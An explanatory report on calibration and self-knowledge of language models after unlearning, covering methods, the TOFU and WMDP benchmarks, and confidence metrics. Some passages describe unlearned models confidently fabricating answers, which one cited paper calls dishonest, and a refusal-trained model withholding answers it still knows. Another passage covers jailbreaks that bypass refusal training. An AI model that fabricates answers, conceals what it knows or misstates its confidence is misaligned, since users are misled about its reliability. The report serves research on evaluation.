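# Calibration and self-knowledge of language models after unlearning

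## What is unlearning, and what should a model know about itself afterwards?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This report is about large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from very large collections of text. In the process, they absorb facts about people, books and pathogens. A developer who wants to remove some of those facts could delete the documents and train again from scratch, but that takes roughly as much computing as the original training. Unlearning methods instead adjust the parameters of the finished model, using a small fraction of that computing.

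Most unlearning research tests whether the target facts are gone and whether the model's other abilities remain intact. Less of it examines the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it gives, and people who rely on the answer need that probability to be about right, a property called calibration. They also need the model to distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot, which is called self-knowledge. Unlearning could disturb both because it changes the parameters that produce the probabilities.

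### Why developers unlearn

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. European and Californian law give people a right to have their data deleted, and a language model may have memorised some of that data. *TOFU* (2024), by Maini, Feng and colleagues, takes as its typical case a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. An early attempt, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), reversed training on selected passages and reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger models.

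Copyright and regulation add to the pressure to unlearn. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted articles, and a EUR 15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. A court later overturned the fine.

The third motive is safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bypass this training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak succeeds. They acknowledge that much scientific knowledge is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so they suggest that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists.

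### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set $D_F$ is the part of the training data $D$ whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set $D_R$ is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way as the original, but only on $D_R$. It gives "as if it had never seen the data" a definite meaning, because it never saw $D_F$. Papers also call it the retrained model, the retain model or the oracle.

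Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact when the unlearned model's parameters have the same probability distribution, over the randomness of training, as the reference model's. Matching the reference's outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Nearly all unlearning methods for language models are approximate, and researchers judge them by comparing the unlearned model's outputs with the reference's when they have one.

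### How the methods work

Most methods fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small, chosen dataset. They minimise a loss (the quantity that training drives down) with two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[L_f\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[L_r\right]$$

The forget term $L_f$ removes the target, the retain term $L_r$ protects the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The retain term is usually the ordinary training loss, so the methods differ mainly in $L_f$. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being modified assigns to answer $y$ for question $x$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability in the original model.

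Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

which lowers the probability of each forgotten answer. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor, so the loss keeps rewarding further reductions long after the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: general performance quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish. Gradient difference adds the retain term,

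$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

and this helps, though it does not give the forget term a floor.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forgotten answer as the rejected one and leaves out the preferred one:

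$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The added 1 keeps the loss from falling below zero. It also scales each gradient ascent step by $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{ref}^\beta)$, a weight that shrinks as the model forgets. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal. With $\beta = 1$, it is about 0.18 once the forgotten answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and about 0.02 at a hundredth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

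A different approach trains the model towards an answer instead of away from one. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of 100 phrasings of "I do not know the answer" and minimised

$$L_{IDK} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{idk}|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

DPO can serve the same end, with the refusal as the preferred answer $y_w$ and the true answer as the rejected one $y_l$:

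$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and hard to optimise. Zhang and colleagues did get it to run on the same benchmark, where the refusals spread: models trained on "I don't know", by either loss, tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

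Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves the answers alone and works on activations, the internal numbers that the network computes as it reads text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the target as a fixed random direction $u$ scaled by a constant $c$. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer and $h_{ref}(x)$ for those of the original model, the loss is

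$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x)\right\|^2$$

Text on the forgotten subject thus produces scrambled activations, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. Li and colleagues also describe a variant, contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), with a less arbitrary target. They ran the original model on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given subject, took the difference in activations, and pushed the model's activations toward the novice side. CUT's direction is meant to represent ignorance of the subject, unlike RMU's random direction. RMU's loss also doesn't specify what the model should output once its activations are scrambled.

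### Two test beds: TOFU and WMDP

Most experiments on confidence after unlearning use one of two datasets. The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto test bed for language models, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. An earlier trial with a looser prompt had produced 50 authors, many of them born in the 1970s, whose book titles often used the words "echoes" and "shadows".

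The 200 authors in TOFU are fictitious, so no model has seen them before. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits). The retrained reference takes little compute because it is the same starting model, fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. This makes TOFU an unusually clean test, but also an artificial one. The model learns the facts in a short fine-tuning run, whereas a real person's details are somewhere in trillions of tokens of pretraining text, so results may not carry over.

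The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and general world knowledge, to measure how far the damage spreads. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them to cover material close to dangerous knowledge without including that knowledge. The biology part, which later work uses most often, has 1,273 questions. For WMDP, the forget set is a body of documents, such as the biology papers the question writers worked from, and the unlearning method does not use the questions.

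WMDP has no retrained reference, since that would require pretraining a large model again without the relevant literature. Li and colleagues instead compare accuracy with chance, which is 25% with four options. On Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, CUT lowered biology accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, though, accuracy on virology and computer security questions fell sharply.

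### What should happen to the model's confidence

On retained facts, the model's confidence should track its accuracy as well as it did before unlearning. This is a separate requirement from keeping the accuracy itself. If a model loses ten points of accuracy and becomes ten points less confident, it has been damaged, but users can still see from its confidence that its answers are less reliable, which they couldn't if its confidence had stayed the same.

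Unlearning should not change a model's answers about related facts or its confidence in those answers. Related facts are facts outside the forget set about the same or similar people, places or subjects. This requirement is easy to state for TOFU, where another invented author is plainly a different person. For WMDP, someone has to decide where ordinary virology ends and hazardous knowledge begins, and the virology result above suggests that current methods do not separate the two where a biology teacher would want.

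After unlearning, a model should be as uncertain about the forgotten facts as the retrained reference, and able to say so. The reference often does better on these facts than one might guess. *Calibration vs Decision Making* (Shukla and Modi, 2026) turned TOFU into four-option questions and tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 1% forget split. The model scored 0.275 before any fine-tuning, close to chance, and 0.675 after learning all 200 authors. The retrained reference, which had never seen the two authors in the forget split, scored 0.550, presumably because the other 198 had taught it what a typical answer looks like. Models after gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and DPO scored between 0.400 and 0.425. The split has only 40 questions, so the gap between 0.550 and 0.400 is six questions and may be partly noise. Still, unlearning may have pushed accuracy below that of a model that never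 saw the two authors, and driving forget-set accuracy as low as possible is the wrong goal.

Removing knowledge from a model does not necessarily make it able to say that the knowledge is missing. Zhang and colleagues take resemblance to the reference model as the whole goal, so they would treat an "I don't know" as a defect if the reference would not have produced one. They count the fluent, wrong answers that NPO with a retain term gives in the usual template as a point in its favour. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, call this behaviour dishonest, because the user gets a made-up answer instead of an admission that the model doesn't know. Their definition of honest unlearning requires the model to acknowledge its limits on the forget set, and to keep doing so when the user asks again.

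The two positions conflict on TOFU in particular. Every question in its fine-tuning data comes with an answer, so fine-tuning doesn't teach the retrained reference to decline, and it may well fabricate answers too. For privacy law, resemblance to the reference is arguably the right test, since the aim is to remove the data's influence. But Gu and colleagues' standard better serves someone asking the model a medical question. It seems sensible to compare the unlearned model's probabilities with the reference's, and to judge separately what the model says it doesn't know.

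### Four answers to one forgotten question

Carmen Montenegro is one of TOFU's invented authors, and she writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn her profile, and a user asks what genre she writes in. The replies below illustrate the four kinds of response that the literature describes. The last two columns give the expected scores on a free-text test and a four-option test.

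| Response | Example reply | Free text | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance admitted | "I do not know the answer." | Wrong | Low |
| Confident fabrication | "Carmen Montenegro mainly writes romance." | Wrong | Low |
| Gibberish | "Carmen writes writes writes writes" | Wrong | Low |
| Known answer withheld | "I do not know the answer," then "historical fiction" when the user asks again | Wrong | High |

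All four occur in practice. Maini and colleagues show a reply about another author that breaks off into repeating the word "running". Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks. The RMU model invented a description of the drug, and the NPO model produced strings of repeated tokens. They also found that a model fine-tuned to refuse declined a large share of hazardous free-text questions but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same subject. Xu and colleagues point out that refusal alone does not establish that the knowledge has been removed.

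Accuracy can expose two of these. Gibberish usually comes with a collapse in accuracy on the retain set, and a withheld answer tends to show up when the test is multiple-choice. Accuracy can't distinguish the first two rows, because a refusal and an invented genre both count as wrong on the forget set, and either model can answer every retained question correctly.

Multiple-choice accuracy does not show whether a model's confidence is calibrated. One model might give each of four options a probability of 25%, while another puts 95% on one option regardless of whether it is correct. Both would get about five of the twenty questions about Montenegro right, but the first model's confidence would match its 25% accuracy, while the second's would be 70 percentage points too high.

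TOFU's own measure of forgetting has the same limitation. Its truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one. Maini and colleagues chose a ratio because two models that never saw an author can differ in the absolute probabilities they assign. But a model that gives "romance" and "historical fiction" 30% each has the same ratio as a model that gives them 1% each, so the ratio doesn't show how confident the model is, which a user would want to know.

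## How do you measure whether a model knows what it knows?

To measure self-knowledge, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was, as a number from 0 to 1. On a four-option test, they read the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token, rescale them to sum to 1, and take the largest as the model's confidence in the option it picks. Free-text answers need other methods, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and spread its probability over all of them.

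Researchers use these numbers to score a model's calibration and its discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other.

### Four scores on 200 questions

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common score. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ answers, it compares the share of right answers, $a_m$, with the average confidence, $\bar{p}_m$, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

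$$ECE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m\left|a_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

For example, a model might answer 200 questions from the retain set before unlearning. It answers 120 of them at 0.9 confidence and gets 108 (90%) right. It answers the other 80 at 0.5 confidence and gets 40 (50%) right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

Now suppose unlearning damages the model, and it gets only 108 of the 200 right instead of 148. If its confidence hasn't moved, it still puts 0.9 on 120 answers, but only 84 of them (70%) are right, and it still puts 0.5 on the other 80, of which 24 (30%) are right. Each gap is 0.2, so

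$$ECE = \frac{120}{200}\times 0.2 + \frac{80}{200}\times 0.2 = 0.20$$

Confidence might instead have fallen along with accuracy. Suppose the model now gives 40 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 36 are right, and 160 with 0.45 confidence, of which 72 are right. It has lost just as many facts, but ECE is still 0, and a user can trust the answers it gives at 0.9 as much as before.

A third damaged model gives every answer a confidence of 0.54. It gets 108 of 200 answers right, or 54%, so its ECE is also 0, although its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that an uninformative model can trivially minimise ECE. A low ECE is even easier to get when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and reports 0.97 for every answer has an ECE of 0.02. ECE also has no sign, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.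 Subtracting accuracy from average confidence does, and for the first damaged model the difference is 0.74 − 0.54 = +0.20.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the gap in the worst bin:

$$MCE = \max_{m}\left|a_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

MCE can reveal a badly calibrated region that ECE averages away. But it isn't weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so chance results in a bin with only two answers can determine it.

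The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$Brier = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. For a group of answers with the same confidence $p$ and accuracy $a$, the average score is $(p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is small when the model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Brier is a proper scoring rule, unlike ECE, because a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Its drawback is that it combines poor calibration and poor sorting into a single number.

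The last score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $R$ for the set of right answers and $W$ for the wrong ones,

$$AUROC = \frac{1}{|R||W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

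where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the confidences matters. If a model halved every confidence, its AUROC would stay the same.

| Model | Right, of 200 | ECE | MCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| After, confidence unchanged | 108 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| After, confidence falls with accuracy | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.64 |
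| After, 0.54 on every answer | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The overconfident model has a higher AUROC than the well-calibrated one below it, and almost the same Brier score as the model that always reports 0.54. A paper that reports only one of these scores can therefore miss or misdescribe the damage. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC are about the minimum to report.

Published Brier scores come in two versions. The one above runs from 0 to 1. Shukla and Modi use the other, which adds up the squared errors over all four options and runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, a model that gives every option equal probability scores 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.149 on TOFU's retained questions before it was trained on the invented authors. Its accuracy was 26%, close to chance, but it gave its answers high probability.

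### The number of bins changes the result

A model's true calibration error doesn't depend on bins, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates of it as inherently biased and highly sensitive to how researchers choose the bins. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have 0.71 confidence and are right 79% of the time, and the other half have 0.79 confidence and are right 71% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the measured gap is zero.

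Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since some end up nearly empty. On four-option questions, the top option always has at least 25%, and a good model's confidence is usually well above that, so several of ten equal-width bins hold few or no answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends bins with equal numbers of answers instead, and bases the number of bins on the size of the test (11 for 1,000 questions, and never fewer than 5). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which picks the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

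How much the number of bins matters depends on the data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE for Llama-3 on a multilingual version of MMLU, using 5 to 25 bins. With 10 or more bins, ECE for languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and English was better calibrated at every setting. But the number of bins can change a comparison between two methods whose ECEs differ by a point or two, as they often do in unlearning papers.

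### P(True): asking a model about its own answer

For free-text answers, one approach is to have the model grade itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. They first sampled an answer from the model, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. They then gave the model a new prompt with the question, that answer labeled "Proposed Answer", and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model puts on (A).

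Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples improved calibration a great deal and AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, more on short answers than on code or mathematics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

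Self-grading is harder than grading someone else's work, because a model tends to find its own samples plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that samples from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the model doing the classifying. An unlearned model that has just invented a fluent biography is likely to find it plausible too. The examples in the prompt should come from the retain set. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs from the test itself, which on a forget set would reveal some of the facts the model was supposed to have lost.

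### P(IK): predicting whether it can answer

P(True) applies to a particular answer, while P(IK), short for "I know", applies to the question before there is any answer. P(IK) is therefore closer to what self-knowledge after unlearning requires.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and marked them right or wrong. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, which computes this probability from the activations at the last token of the question, and trained it on these labels together with the rest of the model.

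On new questions from the same trivia set, the 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. It did worse on other tasks. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.853 when the training data included that task. One score is not enough to judge the classifier, as the arithmetic results show. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 for separating the sums the model could do from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic too lowered the Brier score to 0.042, while AUROC rose only to 0.987.

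The classifier's output also depended on information in the prompt. A 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

A classifier can get a high AUROC by detecting which questions are hard for every model, rather than what a particular model knows. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size with different training data and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore reflects some knowledge specific to the model, but the difference is about six percentage points, and most of what P(IK) picks up may be general difficulty.

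That is a serious limitation for unlearning, which changes what the model knows but not how difficult the question is. A signal that mostly tracks difficulty would hardly change. A second problem is that Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the new output. Doing this to an unlearned model would alter the model being studied, so a researcher would have to freeze it and train only the added part.

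### Confidence in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number along with its answer. This works through any chat interface, including commercial ones that don't reveal token probabilities. But *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most confidence ratings on a 0 to 100 scale cluster on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE changed by up to 13% of its value when the number of bins went from 10 to 20, because a small shift in a boundary moved a large block of answers into a different bin.

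Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on the confidence they state. They offered a model one point for a right answer, took away $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and gave nothing for declining. If the confidence $c$ is correct, answering is worth $c - \lambda(1-c)$ on average, so the model should answer only when

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

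With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is above 0.99. Ten models from 2025 almost never declined, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.474 to 0.846. Wang and colleagues then applied the confidence threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. All ten scores improved, and GPT-5-nano's went from −0.688 to −0.004. The stated confidence was therefore informative, but it was much too high, since every score remained below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

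A yes-or-no question gives a coarser version of the same measure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, had 18 models answer difficult science questions and then asked each model whether it thought it knew how to solve the problem. The score is the share of questions on which the model's judgement matched whether it had answered correctly. A weakness of this score is that it depends on accuracy, so a model that gets 10% of the questions right and always says "no" scores 90%. Li and colleagues report that their weakest human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, the category that contains this test. But the category also tests whether models recognise their own writing, and the human score for that was fixed at 100%, so the gap is weaker evidence about knowledge boundaries than it appears.

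A stated confidence can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. He tested this by inserting a concept's activation pattern into a model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and he calls the ability highly unreliable. An unlearned model that has learned to reply "I do not know" about Carmen Montenegro could be accurate without being grounded. It may decline because training attached the phrase to her name, and it might keep declining even with her biography in the prompt.

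Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used self-knowledge in a slightly different sense, to mean recognising questions that can't be answered. They collected 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and tested whether models expressed uncertainty. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. A model can do well on such questions by recognising their type, but this doesn't work for a question about Montenegro's genre, which has an ordinary answer.

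### Repeated samples and an "I don't know" option

Another way to get a confidence score for free text is to ask the same question many times. Researchers sample $K$ answers, group those that mean the same thing, and divide the size of the largest group by $K$. If 14 of 20 samples call Montenegro a romance writer, agreement is 0.7. The method needs no extra training or access to the model's internals, but it takes many times as much computing as generating one answer and requires a way to decide which answers are equivalent. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

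Agreement among a model's sampled answers differs from the share of those answers that are right, which Kadavath and colleagues used as their training label. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 and picks integers in that range at random. It will be right about three times in four, so the label would put its knowledge at about 0.75, although its samples would hardly ever agree.

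On a multiple-choice test, researchers can add "I don't know" as a fifth option and measure how often the model chooses it, both on questions it would otherwise get wrong and on questions it would otherwise get right. Both rates are needed because a model that always picks the option has a perfect first rate but also declines every question it would have got right. In a related test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option on MMLU with "none of the above", and accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model was biased against the new option, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help. A model may therefore choose or avoid "I don't know" because of its wording rather than what it knows, and one check is to replace it with a decoy option.

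### Probes for the answer and probes for knowing

A probe reads the model's activations directly. In its simplest form it is a linear classifier that researchers fit to $h(x)$, the activations at some layer after the model has read question $x$. Two kinds of probe are easy to confuse. An answer probe predicts which option is correct:

$$P(k|x) = \text{softmax}_k\left(W h(x) + b\right)$$

Here softmax turns one score per option into probabilities that sum to 1, and the fitting procedure chooses $W$ and $b$. If the probe beats chance on questions outside its fitting data, the activations contain information about the answer. A knowledge probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, which makes it a small relative of P(IK):

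$$P(\text{know}|x) = \sigma\left(w^\top h(x) + b\right)$$

An answer probe alone does not measure self-knowledge, and after unlearning it can disagree with the knowledge probe. If the answer probe finds the forgotten genre but the knowledge probe indicates that the model doesn't know it, the fact has survived but the internal signal for it has changed. If the answer probe fails but the knowledge probe still indicates knowledge, the model may treat the author as familiar after losing the facts about her, which would make confident fabrication likely.

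Both kinds of probe need controls. With thousands of activations and only a few dozen questions, a probe can memorise its fitting data, so the test questions have to be about different facts from the fitting questions. A knowledge probe can also respond to a question's difficulty or phrasing, as P(IK) can.

### Pitfalls for unlearned models

A small forget set can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, because ECE adds up the chance errors in each bin without letting them cancel. TOFU's 1% split has 40 questions, or four per bin if they spread evenly over ten bins. If a perfectly calibrated model gives four answers at 0.5 confidence, its accuracy in that bin will be off by 0.19 on average by chance alone. With 360 answers, the average error is about 0.02. In Shukla and Modi's results, the ECE of the model that had learned all 200 authors rose from 0.174 with ten bins to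 0.298 with the finest binning on the 1% forget split, but only from 0.039 to 0.051 on the 90% retain split. MCE was more erratic. For one retrained reference, it went from 0.140 to 0.729 and back down to 0.464 as the bins became narrower. An ECE of 0.2 on a forget set is therefore not comparable with an ECE of 0.04 on a retain set. It is fairer to compare the unlearned model with the reference on the same questions and bins, with error bars from resampling the questions.

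**Clues in the answer options.** One of Shukla and Modi's example questions asks how an author's family background influences his writing about parenting. Only one option mentions nurturing and caring, and the others are about justice, creativity and innovation. A reader who has never heard of the author would choose correctly with high confidence. A model that does the same may not have kept the fact, and its confidence is reasonable. Testing the model on the options with the author's name removed would show how much the clues contribute.

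Gibberish output can make common confidence measures misleading. A model that repeats one token forever may assign each repetition a high probability, so the probability of its output doesn't show how confident it is in an answer. Incoherent samples rarely agree, so measuring agreement across repeated samples makes the model look suitably uncertain. Four-option tests hide the gibberish because they rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to sum to one, even when the model put almost all its probability on something else. Researchers should therefore also report the total probability of the four letters before rescaling.

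Even sound scores can conflict once a model's ability collapses. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that Llama-3 had its worst ECE on Chinese, 41.94%, but nearly its best Brier score among the languages other than English, because low confidence on mostly wrong answers gives a good Brier score. The paper advises against interpreting calibration wherever accuracy is at or below chance. Applied strictly to unlearning, that advice would exclude some of the most interesting forget-set questions, since a model that gives each option 25% and is right a quarter of the time is behaving as it should. Checking first that the model still writes coherent text seems a better filter.

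Unlearning changes a model's activations, and RMU is designed to do so. A probe trained before unlearning may fail afterwards because the information is gone, or because it now lies along a different direction. If the old probe fails but a new one trained on the unlearned model works, the information is still there. The knowledge probe has another problem, because its labels record which questions the original model could answer, and unlearning has made some of those labels wrong.

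Without a retrained reference model, there is no agreed target for confidence on the forget set. Chance is a poor substitute, since the retrained model in Shukla and Modi's experiment scored well above it. If a model learned about a real subject in pretraining, its confidence on questions about a similar invented subject could serve as a rough target, since no model has seen the invented one. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) leave out every metric that depends on a retrained model because such models are too hard to produce, and they say that judging removal without one is an unresolved problem.

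Their paper also uses the word "calibration" in a sense that has nothing to do with confidence. Unlearning methods differ in how much general ability they destroy, which makes them hard to compare. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore mix the parameters of the model before unlearning, $\theta_{ref}$, with those after it, $\theta$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{ref} + \alpha\,\theta$$

They choose the largest $\alpha$ that preserves a set share of the original performance on retained data, then compare how much each mixed model has forgotten. They use "calibration" to mean choosing $\alpha$, which tunes the strength of unlearning. The word can also mean setting a threshold, such as the score at which a system declines to answer. Neither use implies that answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

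## Do unlearned models stay calibrated on the facts they keep?

Only one published study appears to have measured this directly. Shukla and Modi made Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, unlearn some of TOFU's 200 invented authors, and concluded that its calibration error stays about as low as before. Their results support this when the model forgets two authors. When it forgets twenty, calibration on the other 180 gets clearly worse with three of the four methods they tried. In every case, the model also becomes less accurate on the authors it was supposed to keep.

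### How the experiment worked

Shukla and Modi fine-tuned the model on all 200 authors for five passes through the data, and retrained a reference model in the same way for each of the 1%, 5% and 10% splits. They then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and DPO to the model trained on all 200 authors, unlearning each forget set with the settings recommended for each method. To save computing, they did the unlearning with 4-bit LoRA, which stores the model's parameters at low precision and trains only small matrices added to them.

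The test used an existing four-option version of TOFU, with the options in random order, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. Before the model was trained on TOFU's fictional authors, its ECE on the retained questions was about 0.52. Training brought it down to 0.04, the starting point for the comparison. The Brier scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale.

**Retained authors**

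| Model | Acc., 1% | ECE, 1% | Brier, 1% | Acc., 5% | ECE, 5% | Brier, 5% | Acc., 10% | ECE, 10% | Brier, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.418 | 0.687 | 0.040 | 0.415 | 0.694 | 0.039 | 0.410 |
| Retrained reference | 0.663 | 0.047 | 0.450 | 0.693 | 0.032 | 0.419 | 0.639 | 0.038 | 0.478 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.579 | 0.032 | 0.545 | 0.519 | 0.108 | 0.634 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.841 |
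| Gradient difference | 0.591 | 0.026 | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.476 | 0.133 | 0.689 |
| NPO | 0.582 | 0.029 | 0.544 | 0.540 | 0.083 | 0.604 | 0.527 | 0.101 | 0.601 |
| DPO | 0.569 | 0.033 | 0.552 | 0.507 | 0.046 | 0.614 | 0.483 | 0.052 | 0.648 |

### Calibration holds at 1% and mostly fails at 10%

With two authors forgotten, ECE on the retained questions was between 0.026 and 0.033, slightly better than the original 0.040. The improvement is probably noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.02 on 3,960 questions, and the three references varied between 0.032 and 0.047. Accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points, so the model's average confidence must have fallen too. ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it would have been at least 0.05 if average confidence had not changed.

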